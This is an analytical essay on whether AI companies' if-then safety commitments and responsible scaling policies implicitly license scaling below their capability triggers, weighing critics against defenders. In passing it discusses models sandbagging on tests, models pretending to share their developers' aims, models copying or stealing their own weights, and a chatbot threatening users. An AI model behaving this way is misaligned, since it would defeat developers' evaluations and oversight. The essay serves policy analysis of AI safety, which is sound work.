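# Do If-Then Commitments Implicitly License AI Scaling Below Their Thresholds?

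## What an if-then commitment says, and leaves unsaid, about models below the trigger

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if one of its future models has a specified dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay releasing the model or stop developing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes these commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. In its example, a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and responds with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

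The capability that activates the safeguards is called the trigger, "threshold" or "tripwire". A model is below the trigger when nobody has found that it reaches one. Companies keep making their models more capable, largely through scaling, which means training them with more computation and data, and a model can improve a good deal while staying below every trigger. Critics hold that the commitment amounts to permission for that improvement and leaves other people to prove danger. Defenders hold that a good commitment already obliges the developer to show that its model has not reached the trigger.

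### Origins

The idea took shape in September 2023 with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, a nonprofit then named ARC Evals, studies whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. It defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies both the level of capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR also wanted tests that catch early warning signs, a readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

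Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. The name "if-then commitments" also dates to 2023, when *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged the major companies to lay out such commitments as a stopgap until governments finished their regulations. Holden Karnofsky used it as the general name for the approach in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea and was encouraging companies to adopt it, so the primer is an advocate's account, though it is candid about the approach's weak points.

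### A model that can advise a novice on a weapon

Karnofsky built the Carnegie Endowment primer around a single commitment, which he wrote himself so that no company's commercial or legal concerns would make it less clear. The danger it addresses is that an AI model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to, but a capable model available to everyone would give that expertise to anyone who wanted to make one.

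The trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject. He says a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

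If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). Secure storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can strip out the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs that the trigger is near.

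Those signs have to come from tests, but nobody can test for this trigger directly, because a decisive test would require novices to build and release a real weapon. Developers therefore rely mostly on easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these questions would probably give novices poor advice, but one that does well could be either near the trigger or far from it.

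This uncertainty is the reason for a safety buffer, a margin that makes the safeguards start when tests suggest that the capability is close. Under Anthropic's first policy, as the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it, the company would test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods). It aimed for a buffer worth a sixfold increase, so that a model should not cross the whole margin between two rounds of testing. With a buffer, some models that lack the dangerous capability get the full safeguards anyway. For models below the buffer, the commitment still requires nothing beyond further testing.

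Karnofsky deliberately has the commitment leave models without the capability unaffected, and he counts this as a merit, because he wanted to contain the risk without imposing difficult and costly measures on models that do not pose it. This does not mean he thought such models needed no safeguards. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or slow to prepare. He would have developers adopt quick, cheap measures against a risk as soon as it seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

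He also deliberately keeps the list of triggers short. A capability qualifies only if it threatens very large damage, and he suggests requiring a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Skill at fraud, for example, may well not qualify, he says, since banks could improve their defences before the losses grew too large. A model that is good at fraud could therefore be below every trigger and still do a lot of harm.

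### "If" and "only if"

Logically, "if X, then Y" settles nothing about cases where X is absent. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) uses an exchange in which someone asks, "Will you be upset if I call you at home tonight?" and a friend answers, "I will be upset if you call me after midnight." The caller can reasonably conclude that a call at eleven would not be too late, but not that the friend will stay calm whatever he says, since an insult at eleven would still upset the friend. In much the same way, a model below the weapons trigger may be acceptable on that ground and still be objectionable on others.

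But people often hear "if" as "only if", a habit that linguists call conditional perfection. The stock example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", which many hearers take to mean that the child gets no money without mowing. Von Fintel thinks this reading is too strong, because the child could fairly ask whether cleaning the garage would earn the same five dollars. On his account, the offer reliably conveys only that the child won't get the money unconditionally. Applied to AI, this weaker inference is that the developer will not give every model the full safeguards regardless of what the model can do, which nobody disputes.

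Promises seem to push people towards the stronger inference, though. Boukendour (2025), in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, argues that promises lead people to it more dependably than statements of fact, and that advice hardly does at all. The person who makes a promise controls the outcome, and listeners expect to hear all of its conditions. Boukendour gave fourteen English speakers a conversation in which Bo promises Al a cookie if Al makes coffee, then told them that Al made none. Eleven concluded that Al got no cookie, and the other three said they didn't know. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the earlier experiments on promises and threats that Boukendour reviews.

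Larger experiments show that whether people hear "if" as "only if" depends heavily on the question being answered and on what the speaker knows. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner showed people videos of a woman named Mary trying three buttons, each of which played an animal sound only she could hear. Mary then said that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. When she had been asked which of the buttons would play a dog, viewers concluded 65% of the time that the orange button would not. When she had been asked what would happen if the blue button was pressed, they concluded this 22% of the time. In another experiment, viewers drew the "only if" conclusion 72% of the time when Mary had tried all three buttons and 21% of the time when she had left one untried.

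The participants in these studies did not read corporate safety policies, so applying the findings to AI is an argument by analogy. Still, a safety framework has the features that encourage an "only if" reading. The company is making a promise, it controls whether it keeps that promise, and its readers want to know when it will hold back. They may fairly conclude that the company plans to apply the costly safeguards only to models that reach a trigger, and the company is the authority on its own plans. Whether only those models are dangerous is a question about the world, and there the company is closer to Mary with a button she has not tried. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that risks nobody has thought of yet might matter more than the ones on the list.

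### What the silence can mean

A reader who finds no clause about models below the trigger can interpret the commitment in more than one way. On the narrowest interpretation, the developer has made a promise only about models that reach the trigger and has taken no position on the rest. How it treats those depends on the law, the company's other rules, or decisions it has yet to make. It could hold back a below-trigger model that was too good at fraud without contradicting its commitment.

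A second interpretation is tolerance, where the developer intends to go ahead with models below the trigger and its commitment gives nobody grounds to object. Legal theorists would call this a weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids the act. A stronger interpretation is certification, where the developer claims that a model's not reaching the trigger shows it is acceptable, which could be false.

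The three differ in what a developer can be faulted for if a below-trigger model causes serious harm. A developer that took no position on such models has broken no promise and misled nobody. One that tolerated them has also kept its promise, but it accepted this risk in advance, and people can ask why it set the trigger where it did. One that certified the model told the public something untrue.

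The founding texts support different readings. Karnofsky's example fits tolerance best, since he justifies the threshold by the burden of safeguards. METR's definition leans towards certification, because a developer that names the level of capability it can "handle safely" makes a claim about the models below that level as well as those above it. METR also wrote that, if the tests were accurate enough, scaling policies should halt development where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue it where such worries "have not yet emerged". That recommendation depends heavily on the tests being accurate, a condition that is easily lost when people repeat the idea.

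Within a month, some readers worried that METR's text would seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one. METR then revised the text on 26 October 2023 to describe the policies as a first step that companies can take themselves, and to say that it does not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future".

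### Who has to prove what

The choice of interpretation matters most when nobody can tell whether a model has reached the trigger, which may be common. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has a trigger capability. Showing that a capability is absent is harder than failing to find it, because a model that looks harmless in testing may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools.

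Arguments about such cases are usually about the burden of proof, which covers three questions: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be (the standard of evidence), and who loses if it falls short (the default rule). Suppose a developer's new model answers written questions on biology as well as an expert does, but no one has yet tested it with novices in a laboratory. If the standard is that no test has clearly shown the trigger capability, the developer can proceed. If the standard is that tests have ruled the capability out, the developer hasn't met it, and the default rule decides whether the model can go on sale before the laboratory trial. A developer can therefore do all of the testing and still be allowed to proceed whenever the results are inconclusive.

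Small differences in wording can change who benefits from doubt about a model's capabilities. Karnofsky's formula applies if a model "has" the capability. Bengio and colleagues wrote of measures that companies will take if dangerous capabilities "are found", and the example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses a model "found to have" one. Taken literally, "found" means that a developer has no duty to act on a capability that poor testing missed, so doubt favours the developer. "Has" covers undetected capabilities too, but a developer that has not detected one will not know that it is breaking its promise.

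A buffer makes the developer bear some of the uncertainty about what a model can do. The "limit eval", a proposal Karnofsky added in December 2024, does the same. It is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that did well might still lack the real capability, but there would be no practical way left to check. Karnofsky suggests that the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

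None of this requires the developer to argue that a below-trigger model is safe overall. A safety case would, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Affirmative safety requires a developer to show that risk is acceptably low before it proceeds. *Taking control* (2023), a policy report addressed to that year's UK AI Safety Summit, called for this requirement, arguing that responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments would not be enough.

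## The critics' case: scaling is permitted until someone proves danger

The AI policy researcher Akash Wasil raised the main objection to if-then commitments in April 2023, five months before METR proposed responsible scaling policies. He complained that people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities were leaving it to the testers to find evidence of danger, and assuming a model was safe if they found none. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy any model in which ARC Evals (METR's former name) could find nothing wrong. Wasil wanted developers to have to produce evidence that their models are safe, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

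### When testers find nothing

Wasil's main reason was that the stakes are lopsided. If a regulator wrongly holds back a safe model, people wait longer for its benefits, perhaps years or decades. If a dangerous model gets through, humanity could at worst die out or permanently lose control of its future. He also thought testers might miss many dangers. Nobody knew when dangerous capabilities would appear or whether testing would be good enough by then, and a model might have reasons to hide what it could do. Wasil allowed that progress could be gradual enough for people to notice trouble in time, but he didn't want to rely on that.

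Developers also have more money, more staff and better access to their models than outside auditors. Wasil therefore thought developers should do the work, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies run trials before selling a drug. One reader agreed with his conclusion but disliked this comparison, because the FDA has kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another replied that too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while a slow drug regulator can lead to deaths, and that an AI regulator would probably face the same problem as the drug regulator. If so, delay can also harm people, and the stakes are less unequal than Wasil suggested, though still very unequal if extinction is a real possibility.

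In a comment on *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), the sceptic Zed Tarar imagined someone warning that an asteroid would wipe out humanity within 12 months and asking the world to spend 2 percent of its GDP preparing. Tarar wrote that anyone would ask for evidence first, and that fears about advanced AI rest on one assumption after another. The comparison is harsh, but it shows that high stakes cannot shift the burden of proof without some reason to take the danger seriously.

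Wasil was writing about outside auditors, so his argument only partly fits if-then commitments. Under these, the developer usually tests its own models. This addresses his worry about resources, but a company's own evaluators have a reason not to find a capability that would delay a product. The assumption he attacked, that work continues if the tests find nothing, also underlies if-then commitments.

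### What other dangerous industries have to show

By October 2023 critics had actual policies to examine. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, compared them with ordinary risk management. In his account, the operator of a dangerous plant decides how much risk is acceptable, systematically looks for what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each failure would be, and then reduces the risk until it is below the limit. By this standard, an operator that can only say "we don't know" has failed. One of his examples is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years.

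Campos found no such figure in the AI policies. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its first policy described a model at the third level, ASL-3, as "unlikely" to be able to persist on its own in the real world or to get past simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. Campos objected that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below one in a thousand.

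The missing figure also makes it hard to judge where a trigger should be. METR had suggested a bioweapons trigger at the point where a model could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if a model could do this for only 10 percent of them, which would put it below METR's trigger. He wrote that it might or might not be fine, but that nobody can tell without first saying how much risk is acceptable.

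He also complained that the policies list a few dangers but include no systematic search for others. Nuclear accidents tend to surprise the experts. He notes that the engineers at Chernobyl had thought their accident impossible, and that at Fukushima many things went wrong at once. With AI, capabilities that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, and the policies did not seem to him to cover such combinations. A developer could test for every trigger on its list, find none, and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the list omits.

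Campos also told people who see no danger and want proof of it that warnings had already appeared. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and companies could not stop people from getting round their models' restrictions. Neither was a catastrophe, but he cited the physicist Richard Feynman's point about the Challenger disaster that when equipment behaves in ways its designers did not expect, the absence of a catastrophe so far does not guarantee safety the next time. This is a fair reply to the asteroid comparison, although a chatbot's threats are weak evidence that a later model could kill millions of people.

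His own risk estimates are weakly supported. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reports answers several times above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. He doesn't say how many people he asked, and they were hardly a neutral sample. He wanted an independent body to choose a representative panel and survey it. One question he proposed was how likely a catastrophic accident is before tests show that a system has reached the next level, ASL-4. That is close to asking how much danger exists below a threshold.

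Engineers can quantify a reactor's risk because they understand how it works and how it fails, and Campos stresses that nobody understands large language models in this way. If no one can produce the credible numerical estimate he demands, then by his standard the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable and should not go ahead. Campos does not say how long this would hold up AI development, but it could be a long time.

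### Four complaints that critics run together

Many other critics were answering Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Their comments mix four claims: that the default is wrong, that the burden of proof falls on the wrong people, that the label reassures the public, and that the scheme assumes further scaling. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

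The complaint about the default is the closest to Wasil's. In 2023 one commenter described the regime as "just keep going until we can prove that the model has highly dangerous capabilities". Another description was that companies would scale and deploy "if and only if" their own evaluators failed to elicit dangerous capabilities, which is the "only if" reading that promises encourage. Hubinger denied that he was advocating this. Yet his original post counts as advantages that models below some level of capability are fine to release openly, and that the policies will never restrict language models if they never reach the relevant level. He was telling advocates of open release that the policies would not restrict them below the trigger, which goes further than saying nothing about those models.

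The word "prove" is unfair to the original proposal. METR asked developers to name observations that would show that continuing to scale is "(or strongly might be)" unsafe, so strong grounds for suspicion would be enough to require a stop. But the critics are right that a developer doesn't have to stop until there is such an observation.

How much this matters depends on how much risk a person will accept. In a second thread on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one commenter worried that the policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that scaling poses trivial risk until a test is triggered. The commenter shared the intuition that neither current models nor the next generation would threaten humanity's existence, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1 percent risk of killing all eight billion people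 amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Elsewhere, a defender put the overall risk at under 1 percent for as long as Anthropic's tests kept showing that its models had not reached ASL-3, and thought this demonstrated safety to a fairly high degree. Their estimates are not far apart, but they disagree about whether a risk of that size is fairly safe or an enormous gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

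A separate complaint concerns the burden of proof. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, raised it in a comment on Hubinger's post. His organisation had published an open letter earlier that year calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Aguirre wrote that a company which pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did to scale. If the limits come from outside, he thought, developers should have to show outside bodies that scaling is safe before they proceed. Defenders answer that a company which has to test its own models already bears the burden of proof. But judging its own evidence is very different from having to convince a regulator.

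Tests may also underestimate what a model could later do. Hubinger had written that developers can measure capabilities reliably if they take enough care. In the same comments, David Krueger strongly disagreed, because new ways of getting more out of a model arrive often and unpredictably. Another critic described a hypothetical evaluation team that has a month to examine a new model, finds that it cannot copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, and reports minimal risk. After the release, other people build better tools for the model and collect training data that teach models to earn money, and it can then do what it failed to do in the test. Hubinger conceded that his claim was probably too strong, but he still thought developers could manage the problem, for example by keeping their most capable models in-house or giving them only to partners whose tools the developer can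 examine.

Critics also object to the name. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between two participants in these debates, one speaker says the term presents further scaling as the normal course for an AI company and implies that it can be done responsibly. The speaker quotes James Payor, who thought "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). The other speaker agrees that the name is misleading but wonders how much names matter. Campos proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", partly because a safety policy's name should not presuppose the result of the safety test. The dialogue suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments".

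Renaming a policy would not change how a developer treats models below the trigger, but it might change what outsiders believe. The critics' evidence about those beliefs comes mostly from their own experience. Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress towards AGI to stop, say that politicians, investors and others have repeatedly told them that there is an acceptable way to continue scaling. They complain that companies use the policies to "safety-wash" scaling, and that METR presented its proposal as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. They also accuse supporters of the policies of lying about their own wish for a halt. Other readers reasonably objected that a person can want one policy and honestly campaign for a weaker one that has a better chance of being adopted. A few campaigners' recollections are weak evidence about what the public believes, but Karnofsky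 acknowledged the same risk in 2023, when he wrote that governments might treat the policies as sufficient and refrain from doing more.

The claim that the scheme assumes continued scaling draws on its supporters' own statements. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Adam Scholl quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". In the same interview, Amodei called an indefinite or temporary halt an extreme position that made little sense to him. The Carnegie Endowment primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), introduces the commitments as a way to prepare for risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". Aguirre worried that people would assume any pause would be temporary, when it might turn out that nobody knows how to make the next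 generation of models safe, or even that it can't be done.

But not every supporter wants scaling to continue. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky says that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He backs the policies as a compromise with people who see less danger, and adds that agreeing on some conditions for a pause doesn't mean agreeing that there are no others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. So some people who promote these policies hold the assumption, and the companies that write them may well hold it too, but if-then commitments don't require it.

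### Triggers that nobody wrote in 2020

A later proposal, from 2025, was for "retroactive if-then commitments", in which people imagine the commitments they would have written in 2020 and then act as if they had written them. One imagined trigger was an AI model that appears to behave deceptively, or that only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the proposal, models had reached or nearly reached every trigger by 2025, and no halt had followed. Its conclusion is that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put all of them in place.

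But nobody made these promises in 2020, so no company broke one by continuing to scale, and none could have cited one as permission. Models did pass the imagined triggers, but that is very weak evidence of how companies treat models below a real trigger.

The argument does suggest that people's idea of an alarming capability shifts as models improve. This can happen for a good reason, as when someone in 2020 expected any model with a certain skill to be dangerous, then learned from using one that it was not. People may also have gotten used to a danger or not wanted to give up the money, and we can't tell which explanation is right just from the fact that development continued. The exercise is also subject to hindsight, because anyone who writes a 2020 list in 2025 knows which triggers models have since passed and can easily leave out the ones they haven't.

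Implicit permission, where it exists, would be much more serious if companies could move their triggers. If a company raises a trigger each time its models come close, the models will never reach it, and a promise that once ruled out some scaling will rule out none. To show that this has happened, a critic would need triggers that a real company published in advance and a record of what it did as its models approached them, rather than a hypothetical commitment.

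Under the 2025 proposal, doubt about whether a model has passed a trigger does not justify continuing, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous and need not wait until it is definitely dangerous. In one of the proposal's cases, a model technically scored too low to qualify, but came close enough to leave some ambiguity. Its developer would have to pause under the proposal, but could continue under a commitment that applies only to capabilities someone has found. This is the old disagreement about whether developers may continue by default, which a list of milestones does not settle.

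### The argument in steps

The critics don't all argue in the same way, but most of what they say fits into five premises:

1. An if-then commitment puts no limit on scaling or deploying a model that is below the trigger, apart from requiring further tests.
2. A model counts as below the trigger when nobody has found the dangerous capability, even if nobody has ruled it out.
3. Some models that count as below the trigger may carry a serious risk of catastrophe, either because testers missed a capability or because nobody wrote a trigger for the danger.
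4. A developer should not scale or deploy a model that may carry such a risk until it has shown that the risk is acceptably low.
5. Governments and the public take a developer's adherence to its commitment as a sign that it has the risk under control.

The first four claims imply that a developer can keep its commitment in full and still do something it should not do. If the fifth is true, the commitment also makes this conduct look acceptable, which makes it harder to stop.

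The argument holds even if the commitment only tolerates models below the trigger and does not certify them as safe. It also holds if the people who wrote the policy would rather stop scaling, because their policy could still have the same gap.

Better-drafted commitments could remove part of the problem by requiring the developer to rule out the dangerous capability before each step up in scale. They would help less with dangers that nobody has thought of, where Campos's demand for a systematic search is strongest. Whether a developer must show in advance that the risk is acceptably low depends on values as well as facts. Someone who counts the lives that would be lost to delay, or who thinks a risk just under 1 percent is tolerable, may reject that requirement while accepting the critics' other premises.

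## The defenders' case: a good commitment already makes developers argue for safety

Supporters of if-then commitments wrote most of their replies in the autumn of 2023 and conceded a good deal in them. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better ways of using an existing model, would lead to models that pose catastrophic risks. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with many of the ideas in its proposal, thought that models below Anthropic's ASL-3 tier posed a small but non-negligible risk. He would have preferred a lower trigger, or stricter precautions for any model bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that year.

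Two prominent defenders agreed with the critics that a model below the trigger can be dangerous. They and their allies mostly disputed other parts of the argument, above all who has to prove what and how governments would understand the commitment.

### A failed test as evidence of safety

In response to the complaint that companies may keep going until someone proves danger, one defender wrote that "getting labs to check if their models could be dangerous" already puts the burden of proof on the labs. Under a good policy, a developer would have to make a high-quality safety argument before each risky action, such as training a larger model or deploying one more widely.

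For the models of 2023, that argument was simply that tests showed the model had not reached ASL-3, so it was probably safe. The defender's estimate of under 1 percent risk applied only while a developer could make this exact argument, which would "obviously fail at some point". A model might learn to do badly on tests on purpose (sandbagging) before it learned to do the tasks in them. Some dangerous action might be easier than anything the developer tested. The largest of these risks, in the defender's view, was that capabilities might rise so fast that testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would come too late. The defender also wasn't sure that companies would make good arguments voluntarily, or that a regulator would insist on them.

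If this is right, the critics are wrong to say that a model counts as below the trigger just because nobody has found the dangerous capability. A model's failure on a test can be strong evidence that it lacks that capability when the test is much easier than the dangerous task and the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. But once a model passes the easy tests, the developer needs either a harder test that the model fails or a different kind of argument.

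In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt discussed how far developers can rely on tests. Greenblatt thought that if developers scaled in small steps, each about a quarter of the jump from one GPT model to the next, they could build tests that signalled danger before the risk of catastrophe passed 1 percent, though a limit of 0.1 percent might be harder. Habryka could believe this of a system picked at random, but not of one that a company had worked to get past the test with billions of dollars at stake. Greenblatt replied that he wasn't claiming the tests would survive heavy pressure to make a model look weak, and called this a substantial concern.

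He also claimed only that tests could rule out a dangerous level of capability. Once a model reaches that level, a developer would have to argue that its countermeasures would stop the model from doing serious harm without getting caught, or that the model was unlikely to try. Greenblatt thought researchers were very far from being able to tell what a powerful model was inclined to do. He was more hopeful about countermeasures, giving a 70 percent chance that developers could make good arguments of this kind for the first AI systems able to speed up research dramatically, cutting the risk by a factor of three to five while making the models perhaps half as useful.

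In a later review of the dialogue, Greenblatt was more cynical. He thought companies were unlikely to end up with specific, predefined tests that nobody could game. He now preferred that companies commit to a procedure in which a third party examines all the evidence, including the company's internal knowledge, and publicly states the level of risk.

A developer that tests its own models produces evidence about whether they could be dangerous, so critics can't fairly say that outsiders have to produce all of it. But a duty to test doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be or what happens by default when it is inconclusive. A developer could fulfil that duty and still count an ambiguous result as a pass.

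### Safeguards in proportion to the danger

In the version of its announcement in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, METR, then called ARC Evals, originally said it wanted policies that reliably prevent dangerous situations but "aren't unduly burdensome and don't prevent development when it's ...". The case for such policies is strongest where safeguards would destroy something valuable. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, lets anyone study and adapt it. Karnofsky thinks the benefits can be enormous, and that some risks might justify better security for a company's private models without justifying a ban on open release. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, banning its release to prevent weapons development gives up those benefits without reducing the risk.

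A general demand for proof of safety could have drawbacks too. Greenblatt thought developers were quite unlikely to be able to make a good safety case within five years based on understanding their models' inner workings, so requiring one would be close to a ban. Another participant in the 2023 debates leaned towards making developers prove that scaling is safe, but worried that this requirement was circular because the evidence might come only from the scaling it forbade.

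Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, took up the comparison with nuclear power that Campos had used against the policies. Regulators can quantify a reactor's risks partly because they consider only those that could damage the core and release radioactivity. The worries about AI range from bioweapons to the manipulation of public opinion, and mostly concern systems that don't exist yet, so there are no incidents to count or dangerous models to study. Thorough, quantified risk assessments may be impossible to produce until such models exist, and by then the danger may already be significant. Mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop.

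Karnofsky therefore likens the commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn from. He argues that without rough commitments there would probably be no risk management at all until the risks were much clearer. He wants critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. He found few public updates by December 2024, so the companies were not doing especially well by that measure.

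All of this counts against the critics' premise that a developer should not proceed until it has shown that the risk is acceptably low. It is a persuasive argument against requiring expensive safeguards for weak models, but a much weaker one against requiring evidence, because the work needed to rule out a capability depends on the model. A weak model fails even the easy tests, so its developer can stop there. Only developers whose models come close to the trigger need slow, expensive trials, and those models are the most likely to be dangerous. Someone who wants proportionate requirements could reasonably ask for more proof as a model gets closer to the trigger, and many critics would welcome that.

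Proportionality also requires some idea of how large the danger is. If nobody can yet measure it, as Karnofsky says, nobody can be confident that a safeguard is too burdensome. METR also wasn't sure that researchers could devise tests that reliably caught early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

The commitments can affect developers well below the trigger, though. A company that expects to need strong security in two years has to start building it now. Anthropic said, in a passage Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment primer, that several of its teams, including security, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Christiano likewise valued Anthropic's policy for creating urgency about protective measures. This preparation doesn't limit scaling, so the critics are still right about what a developer may do, but the promise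 can make the next models safer before any of them reaches the trigger.

### A promise that optimists and pessimists can both sign

People disagree widely about when AI will become dangerous, and an if-then commitment lets them postpone that argument. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *The current state of RSPs* (2024) that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to a particular sign. Chris Painter of METR made much the same point in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calling the approach an elegant way to use tests of dangerous capabilities.

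In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky thought that people who would not support the immediate pause he wanted should still be able to support a pause under stated conditions. These included people who find the risks far-fetched, people who take them seriously but expect safety research to keep up, perhaps with the help of more advanced models, and people who think the risks are small enough that staying ahead of rival countries matters more. By September 2024, sixteen companies had said they would set out frameworks in this spirit. Their joint text committed them to further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Under that wording, a company has to do more than search for danger, although it makes the assessment itself.

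Someone could accept every premise of the critics' argument and still sign because nothing better was available. Christiano came close to saying this. He agreed that dangers nobody had thought of were a valid concern, but replied, "I don’t think you get to move the burden of proof by fiat". Anyone who wants companies or governments to act on such dangers has to convince them first, and in his view a specific promise helps because outsiders can argue about whether it is good enough, while a vague assurance that a company will be careful gives them little to argue about. His critic answered that Christiano was one of the most influential voices on the subject and might change officials' minds if he tried to do so before settling for a compromise.

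Other readers pointed out that the compromise was one-sided. Karnofsky had called the policies a robustly good compromise with people who held different views, but many people more worried than the policies' supporters had rejected them. Karnofsky agreed that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, which he thought was the most likely way to make progress. One critic thought a middle ground was inappropriate, because you don't have to meet someone halfway when they say their work has a substantial chance of killing you.

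People can agree to the same commitment because they expect different things from it, and this creates a further difficulty. Karnofsky says in the Carnegie Endowment primer that those who expect danger soon may sign because they expect important safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never may sign because they expect to do little more than run tests. One group's expectation will turn out to be wrong. If a model then produces an ambiguous result, the people who thought the danger remote will probably read it as a pass and the others as a warning. Their agreement on the conditional won't help much unless they also agreed beforehand on what to do in case of doubt.

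### Pauses with a condition for ending them

Hubinger argued that people who call for a pause should want these policies. If they want a pause rather than a permanent stop, they must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the policy. He thought that even someone who wanted a full stop would most likely get it through a policy whose requirements were practically impossible to meet.

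He described how this might work in stages. At first, developers rely almost entirely on capability tests, because a model that couldn't take control from humans even if it tried doesn't pose that threat. Governments then turn the companies' promises into law. Before models become capable of a takeover, researchers develop tests of whether a developer understands its model well enough to know that the model isn't merely pretending to share the developer's aims. A developer that can't pass such a test has to stop scaling and put its resources into understanding its models. Hubinger thought this would also help with dangers nobody had listed, because a developer that understood its model would notice if something was wrong.

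Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap where these later tests would go, because any measure of understanding chosen in 2023 would be easy to game. One commenter thought the delay looked bad, as though companies would wait to see which requirements they could meet and then adopt those. The commenter also feared that when it counted, companies would interpret the policy so that they could press ahead. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said it was partly why he wanted more public scrutiny of the policies.

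Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a stricter arrangement in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. Regulators would require developers to stop improving a system once it reached a certain level on standard tests, with a margin for error. Shah's example was a system that could do 80 percent of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 percent reliability. Development could resume only when the developer had shown enough evidence that the risk would not arise, so doubt would prolong the pause. Shah also supported making companies show that their products are safe, though he wasn't convinced that this implied a pause.

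Shah's rule leaves developers as free below the trigger as any other if-then commitment does. He wanted this because safety researchers would get more time with powerful models, and people would gain experience of using them and see what went wrong. He also expected the political will for a pause to grow as the evidence of danger became clearer, so a later pause might last longer. He accepted that less careful developers might catch up during the pause and that progress might speed up when it ended, but he thought both problems less bad than failing to stop. Regulators could make the risk of stopping too late tiny by choosing a low enough trigger.

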